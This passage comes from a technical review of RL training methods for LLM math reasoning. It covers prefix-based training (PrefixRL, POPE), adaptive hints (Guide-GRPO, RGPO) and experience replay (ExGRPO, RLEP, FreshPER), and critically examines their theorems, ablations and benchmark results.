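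MOER also treats the model's continuation as off-policy text, because the model wrote it from a starting point it would seldom have reached alone. Zhong and colleagues measured lower probabilities for these tokens than for those in ordinary rollouts. The softened loss gives expert and continuation tokens a weight of 0.2 when their probability is at least 0.1, and proportionally less below that. MOER restores clipping for the model's own rollouts, with a slightly higher upper limit than usual.

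On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MOER's score of 49.1 is only half a point above ReLIFT's and 0.7 above LUFFY's, which is within the noise of this test bed. Its stronger advantage is stability. It kept training normally with four updates per batch, where LUFFY collapsed. On a programming benchmark, it solved 38.3% of problems against LUFFY's 33.8%. Zhong and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model, larger than the usual test models. LUFFY collapsed partway through that run and MOER did not, but their mathematics averages were close, at 44.8 and 45.9 respectively, and LUFFY led by four points on AIME 2025.

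## The case for starting the model partway through a known solution

Most methods that mix in expert solutions train the model to reproduce the expert's text, and much of their design goes into limiting the harm this does. Prefix methods instead give the model the problem and the opening of a known solution, let it write the rest, and reward it if the final answer is right. The update covers only the tokens the model wrote, so the model is never trained to reproduce the known solution, and training stays on-policy without needing an importance ratio for outside text.

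Suppose a problem takes ten decisive steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3. It solves the whole problem with probability

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006,$$

or about 6 times in a million. If a prefix supplies the first eight steps, the model succeeds with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and a group of eight rollouts contains a success with probability $1 - 0.91^8 \approx 0.53$. About half the groups then give the model something to learn from.

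In real solutions, some steps help much more than others. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) lengthened the prefix on five hard problems and found that accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, then jumped.

The example also shows why learning only the last steps isn't enough. If training makes the model always get the last two steps right but changes nothing else, it solves the full problem with probability $0.3^8$, or about 66 times in a million. That is eleven times better than before, but eight rollouts will still almost never include a correct solution. For the approach to work, either the trainer has to move the starting point back gradually, or practice on the end of a solution has to improve the beginning as well.

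### How PrefixRL builds its training set

Setlur and colleagues call their method PrefixRL. It needs no stronger teacher, because the known solutions come from the model itself.

1. They picked 1,000 competition problems that Llama-3.1-8B had failed in 512 attempts. They had first fine-tuned this model to write long chains of reasoning.
2. For each problem they kept sampling until the model got a right answer, and stored that one trace. This is called rejection sampling.
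3. They cut each trace at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length and added each opening to the problem, which made 3,000 prefixed problems.
4. They trained on these together with the 1,000 original problems, eight rollouts at a time, and masked the gradient on the prefix.

The training algorithm is a simple one, REINFORCE, with advantages computed as in Dr. GRPO. The objective is the expected reward summed over both sets of problems:

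$$J_{\text{pre}}(\pi) = \sum_{x_{\text{pre}}} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_{\text{pre}})}[R] \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[R]}_{J(\pi)}$$

Here $x$ is an original problem, $x_{\text{pre}}$ is a problem with a prefix attached, and $J(\pi)$ is what ordinary RL would maximise.

Collecting the traces takes a lot of compute. If the model fails 512 times on each of 1,000 problems before succeeding, finding one success for each takes more than half a million attempts. The training run, with 400 steps of 128 problems and eight rollouts per problem, uses about 410,000. Sampling a token takes about a quarter of the compute needed to sample it and then train on it, but collecting the traces still accounts for a large share of the total. The paper's title refers to compute that a developer may have already used on the same problems in earlier runs, in which case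 the traces require no additional compute. Setlur and colleagues still count the sampling compute in their main comparisons.

### What the theorems establish

Training on altered problems could teach the model the wrong thing, but Setlur and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, any model that maximises the PrefixRL objective $J_{\text{pre}}$ also maximises the ordinary RL objective $J$. They assume that every stored trace $y$ is correct, and that some model $\mu$ in the class under training produces every stored trace with certainty, so that $\mu(y \mid x) = 1$.

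To prove this, let $C$ be the number of prefixed problems. No model can score more than 1 on any of them, so $J_{\text{pre}}(\pi) \le C + J(\pi)$. The model $\mu$ finishes every prefix correctly and solves every original problem, so it scores $C + J^*$, where $J^*$ is the highest possible value of $J$. A model $\pi$ that maximises $J_{\text{pre}}$ must score at least $C + J^*$, which by the bound above requires $J(\pi) = J^*$.

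This argument depends largely on the assumption that a perfect model is within reach. Without it, improving on the prefixed problems may mean doing worse on the original ones. Suppose one version of the model solves 40% of the original problems and 60% of the prefixed ones, and another solves 30% and 70%. With three prefixed problems for each original, the first scores $0.4 + 3 \times 0.6 = 2.2$ per original problem and the second scores 2.4. PrefixRL would favour the second, although it solves fewer of the original problems, which are the ones that matter.

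The assumption is fairly plausible for traces the model sampled itself, since a model of this size could probably memorise 1,000 of them, but it is more doubtful for human solutions. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, use human solutions in a related method and acknowledge that their setting may violate the assumption. "Correct" means only that the final answer is right, so the theorem holds even for traces whose reasoning is invalid.

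A second theorem bounds how far the trained model falls short of the best one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J^* - J(\bar\pi_T) \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_0)}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}}\right).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $T$ is the number of updates, $N$ is the number of rollouts per update, and $\bar\pi_T$ is a mixture of the models produced during training. $\mathcal{F}$ is a finite set of functions that predict the reward from a partial solution. The first term shrinks with more updates and grows with the distance (KL divergence) between the starting model and the stored traces. The second term shrinks with more rollouts. Ordinary RL would have a further penalty because it trains on the partial solutions the model tends to reach, which may be far from those on the way to a right answer.

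This bound is weaker than it looks. Setlur and colleagues write that the distance grows only with $\log R$ if each trace took at most $R$ attempts to find. This is right if $\mu$ is the starting model restricted to its successes, but the theorem requires a $\mu$ that always writes one particular trace, and the distance is then the negative log-probability of that whole trace. For a trace of 10,000 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 0.3 per token, the distance is 3,000, whereas $\log R$ is only about 7 for $R = 1{,}000$. Averaging over tokens makes the distance small again, but the proof relies on a lemma that requires a sum over tokens, so a factor of the trace's length seems to be missing from the bound. The corrected bound would still be polynomial in the length, but we could learn very little from it about 400 updates on traces of thousands of tokens.

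Setlur and colleagues construct a theoretical worst case in which ordinary RL fails and PrefixRL succeeds. The model has to guess a hidden string of $H$ binary digits and gets a reward only if every digit is right. Each attempt by ordinary RL succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, so at $H = 50$ it would need about $10^{15}$ attempts. PrefixRL has a stored trace containing the string, so it can learn the last digit from a prefix that supplies the other 49, then the digit before that, and so on back to the start. The paper gives the gap in final performance as at least $1 - TN e^{-H}$, but its proof supports a slightly weaker bound, with $2^{-H}$ in place of $e^{-H}$.

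Only one of the two methods being compared is given the solution. A model that copied the stored trace would also solve the problem, so the result shows only that having a solution helps. Experiments are needed to show whether starting from a prefix of the solution works better than imitating it.

### Results on hard problems

The strongest competing method in these experiments was SFT on the same stored traces followed by RL. PrefixRL reached the same training reward with half the compute, including the compute used for rejection sampling. With equal compute, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the original training problems was 30 percentage points higher for Qwen3-4B and 45 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B, where it was more than three times that of the competing method. Ordinary RL improved slowly even with 64 rollouts per problem.

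Part of the saving comes from the model having less to write when it starts halfway through a solution. PrefixRL sampled fewer than half as many tokens per batch as ordinary RL. Its updates were also larger on average and less noisy. As training went on, fewer groups of attempts at the original problems consisted entirely of failures, so the model had more to learn from on those problems too.

On AIME 2025, Setlur and colleagues report that pass@1 rose from 38.2 to 61.3 with Llama, and on HMMT 2025, another competition set, from 29.2 to 49.4. They don't name the baseline for the lower figures, but it is probably the starting model or ordinary RL. It can't be SFT followed by RL, because they put PrefixRL's lead over that method on AIME at 12%, and the reported gain is 23 points. PrefixRL's lead over SFT followed by RL, its strongest rival, is about 12 points, or under 7 if the 12% is a relative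 gain.

This baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be, because it imitated only 1,000 traces, one per problem. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set would reduce its loss of variety but require more sampling. The result is hard to reconcile with the study that found SFT followed by RL better than mixed-policy methods, and the amount of imitation data may explain some of the disagreement. PrefixRL also kept more entropy than this baseline and improved at pass@k as well as pass@1.

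The prefixes don't have to come from the model being trained. Llama learned about as well from Qwen3-4B's prefixes as from its own, and Qwen's took less compute to collect. Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less and took more compute to collect. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's partial solutions are more likely to contain the step that matters.

### How practice on endings improves beginnings

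PrefixRL normally includes the original problems in training, which makes it hard to tell how much the prefixed ones contribute. Setlur and colleagues therefore ran RL on prefixed problems alone and tested the model at every prefix length, including zero. They call any improvement on the original problems back-generalisation.

In each run, the training prefixes fell within a fixed range of lengths. When the range included fairly short prefixes, accuracy rose first at lengths near the range, then at shorter lengths, and finally on the original problems, which had no prefix. When all the prefixes were very long, accuracy on the original problems took much longer to rise, though it had improved measurably by 800 steps. When Llama was trained on very long prefixes from Qwen, it improved little on the original problems even after 800 steps. Back-generalisation therefore weakens as the training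 prefixes get longer and less like the model's own text.

Earlier papers had explained such gains by stitching, in which the model gets better at finishing from good intermediate positions and so benefits on the original problem whenever it reaches one by itself. In the ten-step example, stitching accounts only for the rise from 6 to 66 successes in a million. Setlur and colleagues argue that stitching is not the full explanation, because the model's opening moves on the original problems also changed, although those openings were never part of training. This is possible because a neural network uses the same parameters for every partial solution, so an update on one can change the model's choices on the rest. It would be impossible if the model stored its choices in a table with a separate entry for each partial solution.

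They studied this on two hard problems, using prefixes from one trace per problem, and used keywords to track which strategies the model mentioned. On the first problem, more than 90% of the prefixes didn't contain the keyword, but its frequency in the model's continuations still moved closely with its frequency in the openings of solutions written from scratch.

On the second problem, the stored trace used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which determines whether a network can have a given number of links at each point. More than half of the prefixes mentioned the theorem, as did about 90% of the model's continuations at the start of training. The share of continuations mentioning it then fell steadily, while mentions of a theorem of Dirichlet, at first in fewer than 2% of responses, became more common. The same shift appeared when the model worked without a prefix. The model had replaced the strategy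 it was shown with one that earned more reward, whereas imitation would have favoured the original strategy. This is good evidence that the prefix does not act as a hidden target, though it comes from only two problems and a keyword search doesn't distinguish using a theorem from mentioning it.

A further experiment placed a different problem and its full solution before the problem the model had to solve. One problem was about friendships among 300 people, and another was about fixtures in a 30-team league. In both, the question is whether every member of a group can have exactly $k$ links, and the same general strategy solves them. A third problem, about the projection of a sphere, was unrelated. The starting model rarely solved any of the three.

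Setlur and colleagues trained the model on the league problem while showing it the solved friendship problem. Its pass@4 reached 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, which it had seen solved but had not been trained to solve. Ordinary RL on the league problem alone reached 18% on that problem and transferred little to the friendship problem. Showing the model an unrelated problem instead gave about the same result as ordinary RL.

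They conclude that back-generalisation can be stronger than the usual transfer between related problems. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the model had a correct solution to the friendship problem in view throughout one run and had none in the other. But the model didn't copy that solution, because its probability of writing it barely rose during training and it reached the right answer in different words. It probably learned the approach from the solution.

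How training from partway through a solution affects the model's behaviour at the start is still a guess. Models that write long chains of reasoning often go back, check earlier steps and start again, so a rollout that begins halfway through a solution may return to a position much like the start. If the model represents the two positions similarly, rewarding the rollout also changes how the model behaves at the start. Training on one problem would then have little effect on unrelated problems, because they share few such positions.

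### A shorter hint and an instruction

PrefixRL shows the model at least 40% of a solution. POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration), from Qu and colleagues, uses much shorter prefixes of human-written solutions and tells the model to study the partial solution and continue from where it stops. Setlur is first author of the PrefixRL paper and joint first author of the POPE paper, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

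For each hard problem, POPE tries prefixes of a known solution at evenly spaced lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the initial model succeeds at least once. If none works, it uses a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Training then uses equal numbers of problems with and without a prefix. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and tested it without prefixes.

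| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| Hard, with and without hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard, plus 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard, with and without hints, plus 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

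On the hard problems alone, ordinary RL produced most of the gain in pass@1, and hints added about two points. Hints added nearly ten points to pass@16, which means the model could solve more of the problems at least occasionally.

Hints made far more difference once the training set also contained easy problems. Without hints, pass@1 on the hard set then fell to 2.2. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which RL keeps improving the model on problems that already bring reward and makes slower progress on the rest. Hints reduce this imbalance by letting the model earn some reward on hard problems from the start. Most real training sets mix easy and hard problems, so this result is more useful than the one from hard problems alone. On AIME 2025, though, nearly all the gain came from the easy problems rather than the hints.

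SFT on the same human solutions in full left pass@1 at 2.0 on the hard set and reduced the AIME 2025 score to 33.9, below the starting model's. Human solutions are short and leave out the checking and false starts that these models rely on. Qu and colleagues also couldn't get LUFFY to train stably with the human solutions. Human-written solutions therefore look clearly more useful as hints than as text to copy.

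The POPE and PrefixRL papers differ less about the mechanism than their use of the word "stitching" suggests. Stitching is central to Qu and colleagues' explanation of POPE, and this seems to contradict the PrefixRL paper. But POPE also trains on problems without hints. When the model happens to reach a good intermediate position by itself, it can now finish from there, and the reward strengthens the steps that led to it. Both papers also rely on the model's habit of returning to earlier steps.

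### Hints only after failure

A model doesn't need a hint on a problem it can already solve sometimes. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guide-GRPO, which gives a hint only when every rollout in a group has failed, then samples a second group with the hint in the prompt. GPT-4o writes the hints from a reference solution. They describe a general approach but give no steps, so the model still has to work out the whole solution.

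Unlike PrefixRL, Guide-GRPO trains the model to write the successful solution without the hint. It treats the hinted rollouts as off-policy data and weights each token by

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_t \mid q, h, o_{<t})},$$

where $q$ is the problem, $h$ the hint and $o_t$ the token. The numerator leaves the hint out. This is the importance ratio again, with its usual weakness: the weight is tiny on the steps for which the model most needed the hint. Nath and colleagues add a further reweighting of these ratios, similar in purpose to LUFFY's policy shaping.

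Their theory runs into the same limit. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ unaided, the extra improvement from one Guide-GRPO update is proportional to

$$(1-p)^k\, p,$$

multiplied by the average advantage of the hinted rollouts, where $k$ is the group size. The factor $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that the whole group fails, and it supports their case for saving hints for hard problems. The other factor, $p$, means that the benefit disappears if the model could never have solved the problem alone. With groups of eight, the product peaks at about 0.043, when the model succeeds 11% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, it is about 0.001. By this analysis Guide-GRPO mainly helps with problems that are moderately hard, where ordinary RL would get a signal from most groups anyway.

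Guide-GRPO raised the average score across mathematics benchmarks by up to 4% over ordinary GRPO, in tests on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On MATH-500, the smaller model scored 82.7 with Guide-GRPO and 80.8 with a version of GRPO that discards groups with no signal. These gains are modest, but the larger model is well above the usual size in this field, which gives some reason to think that hints can help beyond small models.

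BREAD, a 2025 method, stays closer to the expert's text. It inserts a prefix from an expert solution and branches several rollouts from that point, which its developers call an anchor. The rollouts in a branch are identical up to the anchor, so differences in their rewards come from what the model did afterwards. According to Qu and colleagues, earlier work of this kind mostly used models that write short answers, on problems that weren't especially hard. Such models rarely revisit their steps, so they may need more varied starting points than POPE's single prefix per problem.

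Prefix-RFT, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, also lets the model finish an expert's opening, but it trains on the opening as well as the continuation. Like MOER, it is a hybrid of prefixes and imitation. Because the model has to write the opening itself at test time, training on it teaches this skill directly instead of relying on back-generalisation. The drawback is that the update again includes unlikely expert tokens, which PrefixRL masks to avoid instability. If the opening also shares the continuation's advantage, a failed attempt makes the expert's correct steps less likely. PrefixRL's success suggests that training on the opening isn't always necessary, but it doesn't show that such training is harmful. Neither the PrefixRL paper nor the POPE paper compares its method with Prefix-RFT.

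### Whether the model comes to depend on the hint

A model that practises finishing partial solutions may get better at using them without getting better at solving whole problems. This would defeat the purpose of the training, because the model won't be given partial solutions when it is in use.

PrefixRL and POPE both improved results on tests without hints, which is the main evidence against the model becoming dependent on prefixes. The strongest support comes from the training runs that used only prefixed problems. The model had a prefix in every training example, yet its accuracy without one still improved, which would not have happened if it depended on the prefix completely.

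A model can still come to depend partly on its hints. Qu and colleagues changed POPE's instruction so that the model had to continue without repeating, rephrasing or mentioning any part of the hint. This improved results on problems with hints but lowered pass@32 on the same problems without them. They designed the test to check their explanation of transfer, since a model that can't go back over the hint stays further from the start of the problem. The test also shows that a small change in wording can make a model rely more on its hints. Results on hinted problems are therefore a poor measure of progress and could lead a developer to choose the worse of two methods.

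In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO), Phan, Hegde and colleagues (2026) try to keep the model from depending on hints. They let the model write a solution while it can see a rationale, meaning all or part of a reference solution, and then train it to write the same solution from the problem alone. They argue that training with the rationale still in the prompt would teach the model to rely on it. The PrefixRL experiments suggest that this claim is too strong, but removing the rationale does match training to the way people will use the model.

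Each round of RGPO starts with ordinary rollouts and an ordinary RL update. If a problem has a hint, the model then tries again with the hint, and RGPO keeps the new solution only if it earns a higher reward than every unaided attempt. RGPO adds an SFT loss on the solutions it keeps to the RL loss. This resembles BEPA, which turned expert traces into plans for the model to follow and then left the plans out. Because RGPO uses SFT for this step, it avoids the tiny weights that limit Guide-GRPO.

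RGPO also adjusts the hint for each problem. It divides the reference solution into $N$ parts and shows none of them at first. After a pass through the data in which every attempt at a problem fails, it reveals one more part, and after a pass with any success it hides one. With $K$ unaided attempts per problem, the hint tends to shrink once the model's success rate exceeds

$$p_\star = 1 - 2^{-1/K},$$

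the rate at which all $K$ attempts fail half the time. For eight attempts it is about 8%.

Phan and colleagues also analyse a simplified model with only two possible responses, assuming that strong enough hints lead to success with at least some fixed probability. If the initial success rate is $p_0$, the expected time to reach a given success rate grows with $\log(1/p_0)$ under RGPO and at least as fast as $1/p_0$ under ordinary GRPO. For the ten-step problem above, $\log(1/p_0)$ is about 12 and $1/p_0$ is about 170,000. The assumption may fail on the hardest problems, where the model can't use even a good hint. Phan and colleagues report that RGPO beat ordinary RLVR and several hybrid methods, for both language models and models that also read images, and they credit much of the gain to the adaptive hints.

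Removing the hint brings back some of the risks of imitation. A solution written with help may contain a step that makes sense only with the rationale, and SFT still trains the model to write that step. RGPO wouldn't catch this because it checks only that the solution earns more reward. On the hardest problems, the model may eventually see the entire reference solution and could then write little more than a paraphrase of it. Training on that paraphrase would be close to ordinary SFT, except that the wording is the model's own.

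## The case for replaying the model's own past successes

During ordinary RLVR, a model finds many correct solutions without an expert or a hint. Replay methods store these solutions and train the model on them again instead of discarding them after one round of updates.

The waste matters most on problems the model rarely solves. At 128 problems per step, one pass through the shared set of 45,000 takes about 350 steps. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains a success on about one visit in 13. If the model didn't improve, successes on that problem would come about 4,600 steps apart. Runs in this field usually last well under 1,000 steps, so any success on that problem is probably the only one of the run.

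The model's own past solutions also suit it better than an expert's because they came from an earlier version of the same model, so most of their tokens are still likely. This usually keeps the importance ratio near 1. The ratio is also easy to compute, because the trainer can record each token's probability when the model writes it.

But a buffer can't hold a solution the model has never found, so replay can't help directly with problems the model has never solved. In the main experiment by Zhan and colleagues, about half of the training problems were still unsolved by the later stages.

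Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay in 1992, and DeepMind's Atari-playing agents made it standard two decades later. Prioritised replay, which Schaul and colleagues published in 2016, draws stored experiences in proportion to how far the outcome differed from the agent's prediction. The Atari agents learned to predict the value of each action, so they could learn from an action's result regardless of which version of the agent took it. GRPO directly adjusts the probabilities of the model's choices, so it has to account for which version of the model made them.

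### How ExGRPO chooses what to replay

ExGRPO, Zhan and colleagues' method, fills half of each batch with new problems and half with problems from the buffer.

1. After each group of rollouts, it stores the correct ones under their problem and records the problem's latest success rate.
2. If every attempt at a problem succeeds, it retires the problem and removes it from the buffer.
3. It sorts the remaining problems into buckets by success rate. A bucket with success rate $a$ gets a sampling weight proportional to $e^{-(a-0.5)^2/2}$, which is highest at 50%.
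4. For each problem it draws, it picks the stored trace with the lowest entropy under the current model.
5. The model writes seven new attempts at the problem, and the stored trace completes the group of eight.

Replay starts only once more than 35% of the model's attempts in a training batch are correct (a batch pass@1 above 35%). This keeps the poorest early solutions out of the buffer. Zhan and colleagues dropped this condition for Llama-3.1-8B because ordinary training of that model collapsed.

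ExGRPO doesn't save much compute. It still samples seven rollouts for each replayed problem, so it samples only about 6% fewer in total. Each training step took 19% longer than in on-policy RL with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 2% longer with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The method needs little extra memory, since 202,011 stored traces took up 1.77 GB. Zhan and colleagues call it data-efficient because it uses half as many new problems per step, but its advantage has to come from better learning rather than from less computation per step.

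### The study behind the selection rules

Zhan and colleagues based the 50% target on a preliminary study. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by ordinary RL, each on easy, medium or hard problems as judged by the model's current success rate. The copy trained on medium problems, with success rates of roughly 25% to 75%, averaged 42.3 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.6 for the copy trained on harder problems and 41.1 for the one trained on easier problems. Training on all the problems gave 45.3.

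These differences are too small to show that medium problems are best. The medium copy also trained on about 15% more problems per update than the hard one (23.9 compared with 20.8). The mathematics of the algorithm supports the rule better, since groups split evenly between successes and failures give the largest updates. Under Dr. GRPO, the update is multiplied by 0.25 for four successes in eight and by 0.11 for one in eight.

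For the entropy rule, Zhan and colleagues asked a larger model, Qwen3-32B, whether the reasoning in correct rollouts was valid. Rollouts with valid reasoning had lower entropy on average. They worry that repeatedly replaying rollouts that reached correct answers by luck could spread the errors in their reasoning, which they call a snowball effect.

It isn't clear exactly what they measured. Their algorithm computes the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(o_t)$ over the tokens $o_t$ of the stored trace. This is the logarithm of perplexity, which they compare with entropy in their appendix and find less useful. By this formula, the rule picks the trace with the highest average log-probability per token under the current model. That would also favour the traces that are least out of date, which could help even if their reasoning is no better.

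### Why the stored trace gets so little weight

ExGRPO corrects a replayed trace with the importance ratio $w$ and then applies LUFFY's policy shaping, so the weight on the log-probability gradient becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,w}{(w+0.1)^2}.$$

In LUFFY, the input to this function was a probability, often a small one. Here it is a ratio, $w$, that is usually close to 1, so shaping mostly reduces the influence of replayed tokens. At $w=1$, when a token's probability hasn't changed, its weight is 0.083, about a twelfth of what it would be in a fresh rollout. The weight rises to 0.25 if the token's probability has fallen to a tenth of its earlier value, and drops to 0.045 if it has doubled.

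Without shaping to reduce the replayed update, ExGRPO averaged 41.2, four points below on-policy RL, and entropy dropped sharply early in training. So replaying a model's own old solutions at full strength can still harm training, even though they resemble what it would write now. Zhan and colleagues don't report a version that multiplies the replayed update by a constant one-twelfth instead, which would show whether the exact shaping function matters.

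Suppose all seven new attempts at a replayed problem fail. The stored success has an advantage of +0.875 and each failure has −0.125. After shaping, the success counts for only about +0.07, while the failures together count for −0.875. If the traces are equally long, most of the update lowers the probability of the failures. The stored success matters mainly because it raises the group's average. Without that, the failures would produce no update.

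Zhan and colleagues also prove that replay with exact importance weights leaves the expected update unbiased. Their proof assumes that the stored trace is a random draw from the older model, but ExGRPO stores only correct traces and picks the one with the lowest entropy. If the older model solved a problem 10% of the time, a random draw would be correct 10% of the time, whereas the buffer always supplies a correct trace. The proof also uses the product of the token ratios, while the algorithm shapes each ratio separately. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that this shaping introduces bias.

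### Results in mathematics

Zhan and colleagues compared ExGRPO with on-policy RL on five models. These are averages over the six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | On-policy RL | ExGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.0 | 45.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16.0 | 30.0 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.4 | 35.2 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.7 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.2 | 19.9 | 23.0 |

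Most of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B came from the competition sets, where scores rose by 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on AMC. The score on Minerva fell by 2.2 points.

Training Llama-3.1-8B with on-policy RL had collapsed, but replay prevented this, and rewards rose during training. Zhan and colleagues think this happened because the model could return to its few early lucky successes. That fits the original argument for replay, but the final score of 6.1 is still very low. Yan and colleagues reached 9.6 with the same model by using ordinary RL on an easier set of problems, so choosing suitable problems may help a weak model more than replay.

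Zhan and colleagues also continued training from a LUFFY checkpoint that scored 50.1. On-policy RL lowered the score to 48.7, more LUFFY training raised it to 50.4, and ExGRPO raised it to 51.4. This suggests that replay can be used after training on expert traces as well as instead of it. ExGRPO gained only 1.3 points over the checkpoint, though, so the clearer result is that it avoided the decline seen with on-policy RL.

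### How much of the three-point gain is real

The ablations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B raise doubts about the size of the gain.

| Version | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| ExGRPO, with half of each batch replayed | 48.3 |
| A quarter replayed | 46.4 |
| Three quarters replayed | 44.8 |
| Random choice of stored problem | 46.7 |
| Random choice of stored trace | 46.3 |
| Random choice of both | 46.1 |
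| Highest-entropy trace instead of lowest | 46.0 |
| Wider sampling around 50% | 46.2 |
| Narrower sampling around 50% | 46.2 |
| Sampling centred on 25% | 46.3 |
| No importance ratio | 47.1 |
| No shaping | 41.2 |
| On-policy RL | 45.3 |

In the tests of sampling width and centre, the score drops from 48.35 with the default settings to about 46.2. Zhan and colleagues take this as evidence that their settings are right, but the settings barely affect which problems the model sees. By default, the bucket of problems the model solves in one of eight attempts gets 93% as much weight as the bucket it solves in four of eight. Wider sampling raises this to 97%. If all the buckets contain problems, this change moves about one replayed problem in 160 to a different bucket.

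Such a small change seems unlikely to lower the score by two points. Narrower sampling moves about one problem in 30 and produces the same average. More likely, scores vary by a point or two from one training run to the next, and the default run scored high by chance. Nearly three quarters of the gap between default and wider sampling comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Averaging over 32 runs of the test doesn't remove variation between training runs.

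The seven versions of ExGRPO that differ from the default only in which problems or traces they replay average 46.3. If that is closer to ExGRPO's typical score, replay gains about one point over on-policy RL on this model instead of three. Test results may also have influenced the choice of default, since Zhan and colleagues monitored training on 2,200 questions taken from the test benchmarks.

The results on the other models are better evidence that replay helps. If ExGRPO and on-policy RL were equally good, ExGRPO would beat on-policy RL on all five models only one time in 32. Together, the experiments are fair evidence that replay has some benefit, but weak evidence for the particular selection rules.

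The results with heavy replay need the same caution, because at three quarters replay the score was only half a point below that of on-policy RL. A lower score is plausible, since three quarters replay leaves few new problems in each batch, and the large drop without shaping also suggests that a model can have too much replay. Zhan and colleagues also tried returning 10% of retired problems to training every 25 steps, but that didn't help either, and the average was 45.3.

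### Starting again with the answers from an earlier run

Other replay methods differ in what they store, when they reuse it and how they correct for its coming from an older version of the model. RePO (2025) stores early rollouts and reuses them later in the same run, without ExGRPO's selection rules. Zhan and colleagues trained a model with ExGRPO using RePO's data and settings. It scored 41.3, against 39.2 for RePO's released model, though RePO's model did better on AIME 2024. The comparison had no on-policy baseline, so it doesn't show how much either method gained from replay.

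ReMix, also from 2025, reuses earlier rollouts mainly to make training more efficient. Retrospective replay, which resembles the prefix methods, stores promising partial solutions from early in training and has the model continue from them later. Its purpose is to let the model return to ideas it found before it was good enough to finish them. It identifies promising partial solutions with PPO's second network, which estimates how likely each one is to succeed.

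In *RLEP*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reused correct answers from one training run in the next. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary RL for 400 steps, sampled 64 answers per problem from the trained model, and kept the correct ones. They then restarted training from the original model, adding two stored answers to each group of 16 new rollouts.

The second run matched the first run's best score on AIME 2024 after 135 steps instead of 380, and on AIME 2025 after 50 steps. Its best scores were also higher, at 39.9 compared with 38.2 on AIME 2024 and 22.3 compared with 19.8 on AIME 2025. On AMC 2023 it scored 82.2 compared with 77.0. The AIME gains are less than one problem out of 30 on each test, and they are differences between the highest points of two training curves. The step counts also exclude the first run, so RLEP saves compute only if a developer has already done that run.

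RLEP unusually treats stored answers as though they were generated by the same model version as the new rollouts. Its correction divides each token's probability by the probability under that version. The ratio therefore starts at 1 for every replayed token, and the first update is the same as SFT on the stored answer, weighted by its advantage. Since the stored answers come from a fully trained model, RLEP resembles learning from a stronger model that began from the same starting point. This may explain why it works without ExGRPO's heavy reduction in weight.

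### Old solutions go stale

As training continues, the current model moves away from the versions that wrote the stored traces. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss by effective sample size, the number of fresh samples that would give as precise an estimate as $n$ old, reweighted ones. They show that

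$$\text{ESS} \le n\,e^{-D_{KL}},$$

where $D_{KL}$ is the divergence between the current model and the version that wrote the samples.

In the earlier example, the source chose between two tokens at 50–50 and the current model chooses at 55–45. The divergence is 0.005 per token, or 5 over a trace of 1,000 tokens. By this bound, an old trace is worth at most 0.7% of a fresh one. The exact figure, calculated from the variance of the weights, is about 0.005%.

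Their method, FreshPER, lowers a stored trajectory's priority as it ages. They assume that the divergence grows steadily with training, which gives

$$p_i = (|r_i| + \epsilon)\,e^{-\Delta_i/\tau}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the trajectory's reward, $\Delta_i$ is its age in training steps, $\epsilon$ is a small constant and $\tau$ sets the rate of decay. With the default $\tau$ of 500, the priority halves every 347 steps. After each update on new data, FreshPER makes two more on data from the buffer.

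Ma and colleagues tested FreshPER mainly on tasks where a model acts over several turns. A 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine reached 74.2% accuracy with FreshPER, 50.8% with on-policy RL and 33.6% with prioritised replay without age decay. On a simple version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where scores range from −1 to 3, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 2.30 with FreshPER, 0.49 with on-policy RL and −0.91 with prioritised replay without age decay. The gain was smaller on AIME problems, where accuracy rose from 20.5% with on-policy RL to 24.2% with FreshPER. Replay gave no real benefit on two tasks that were easy or nearly solved.

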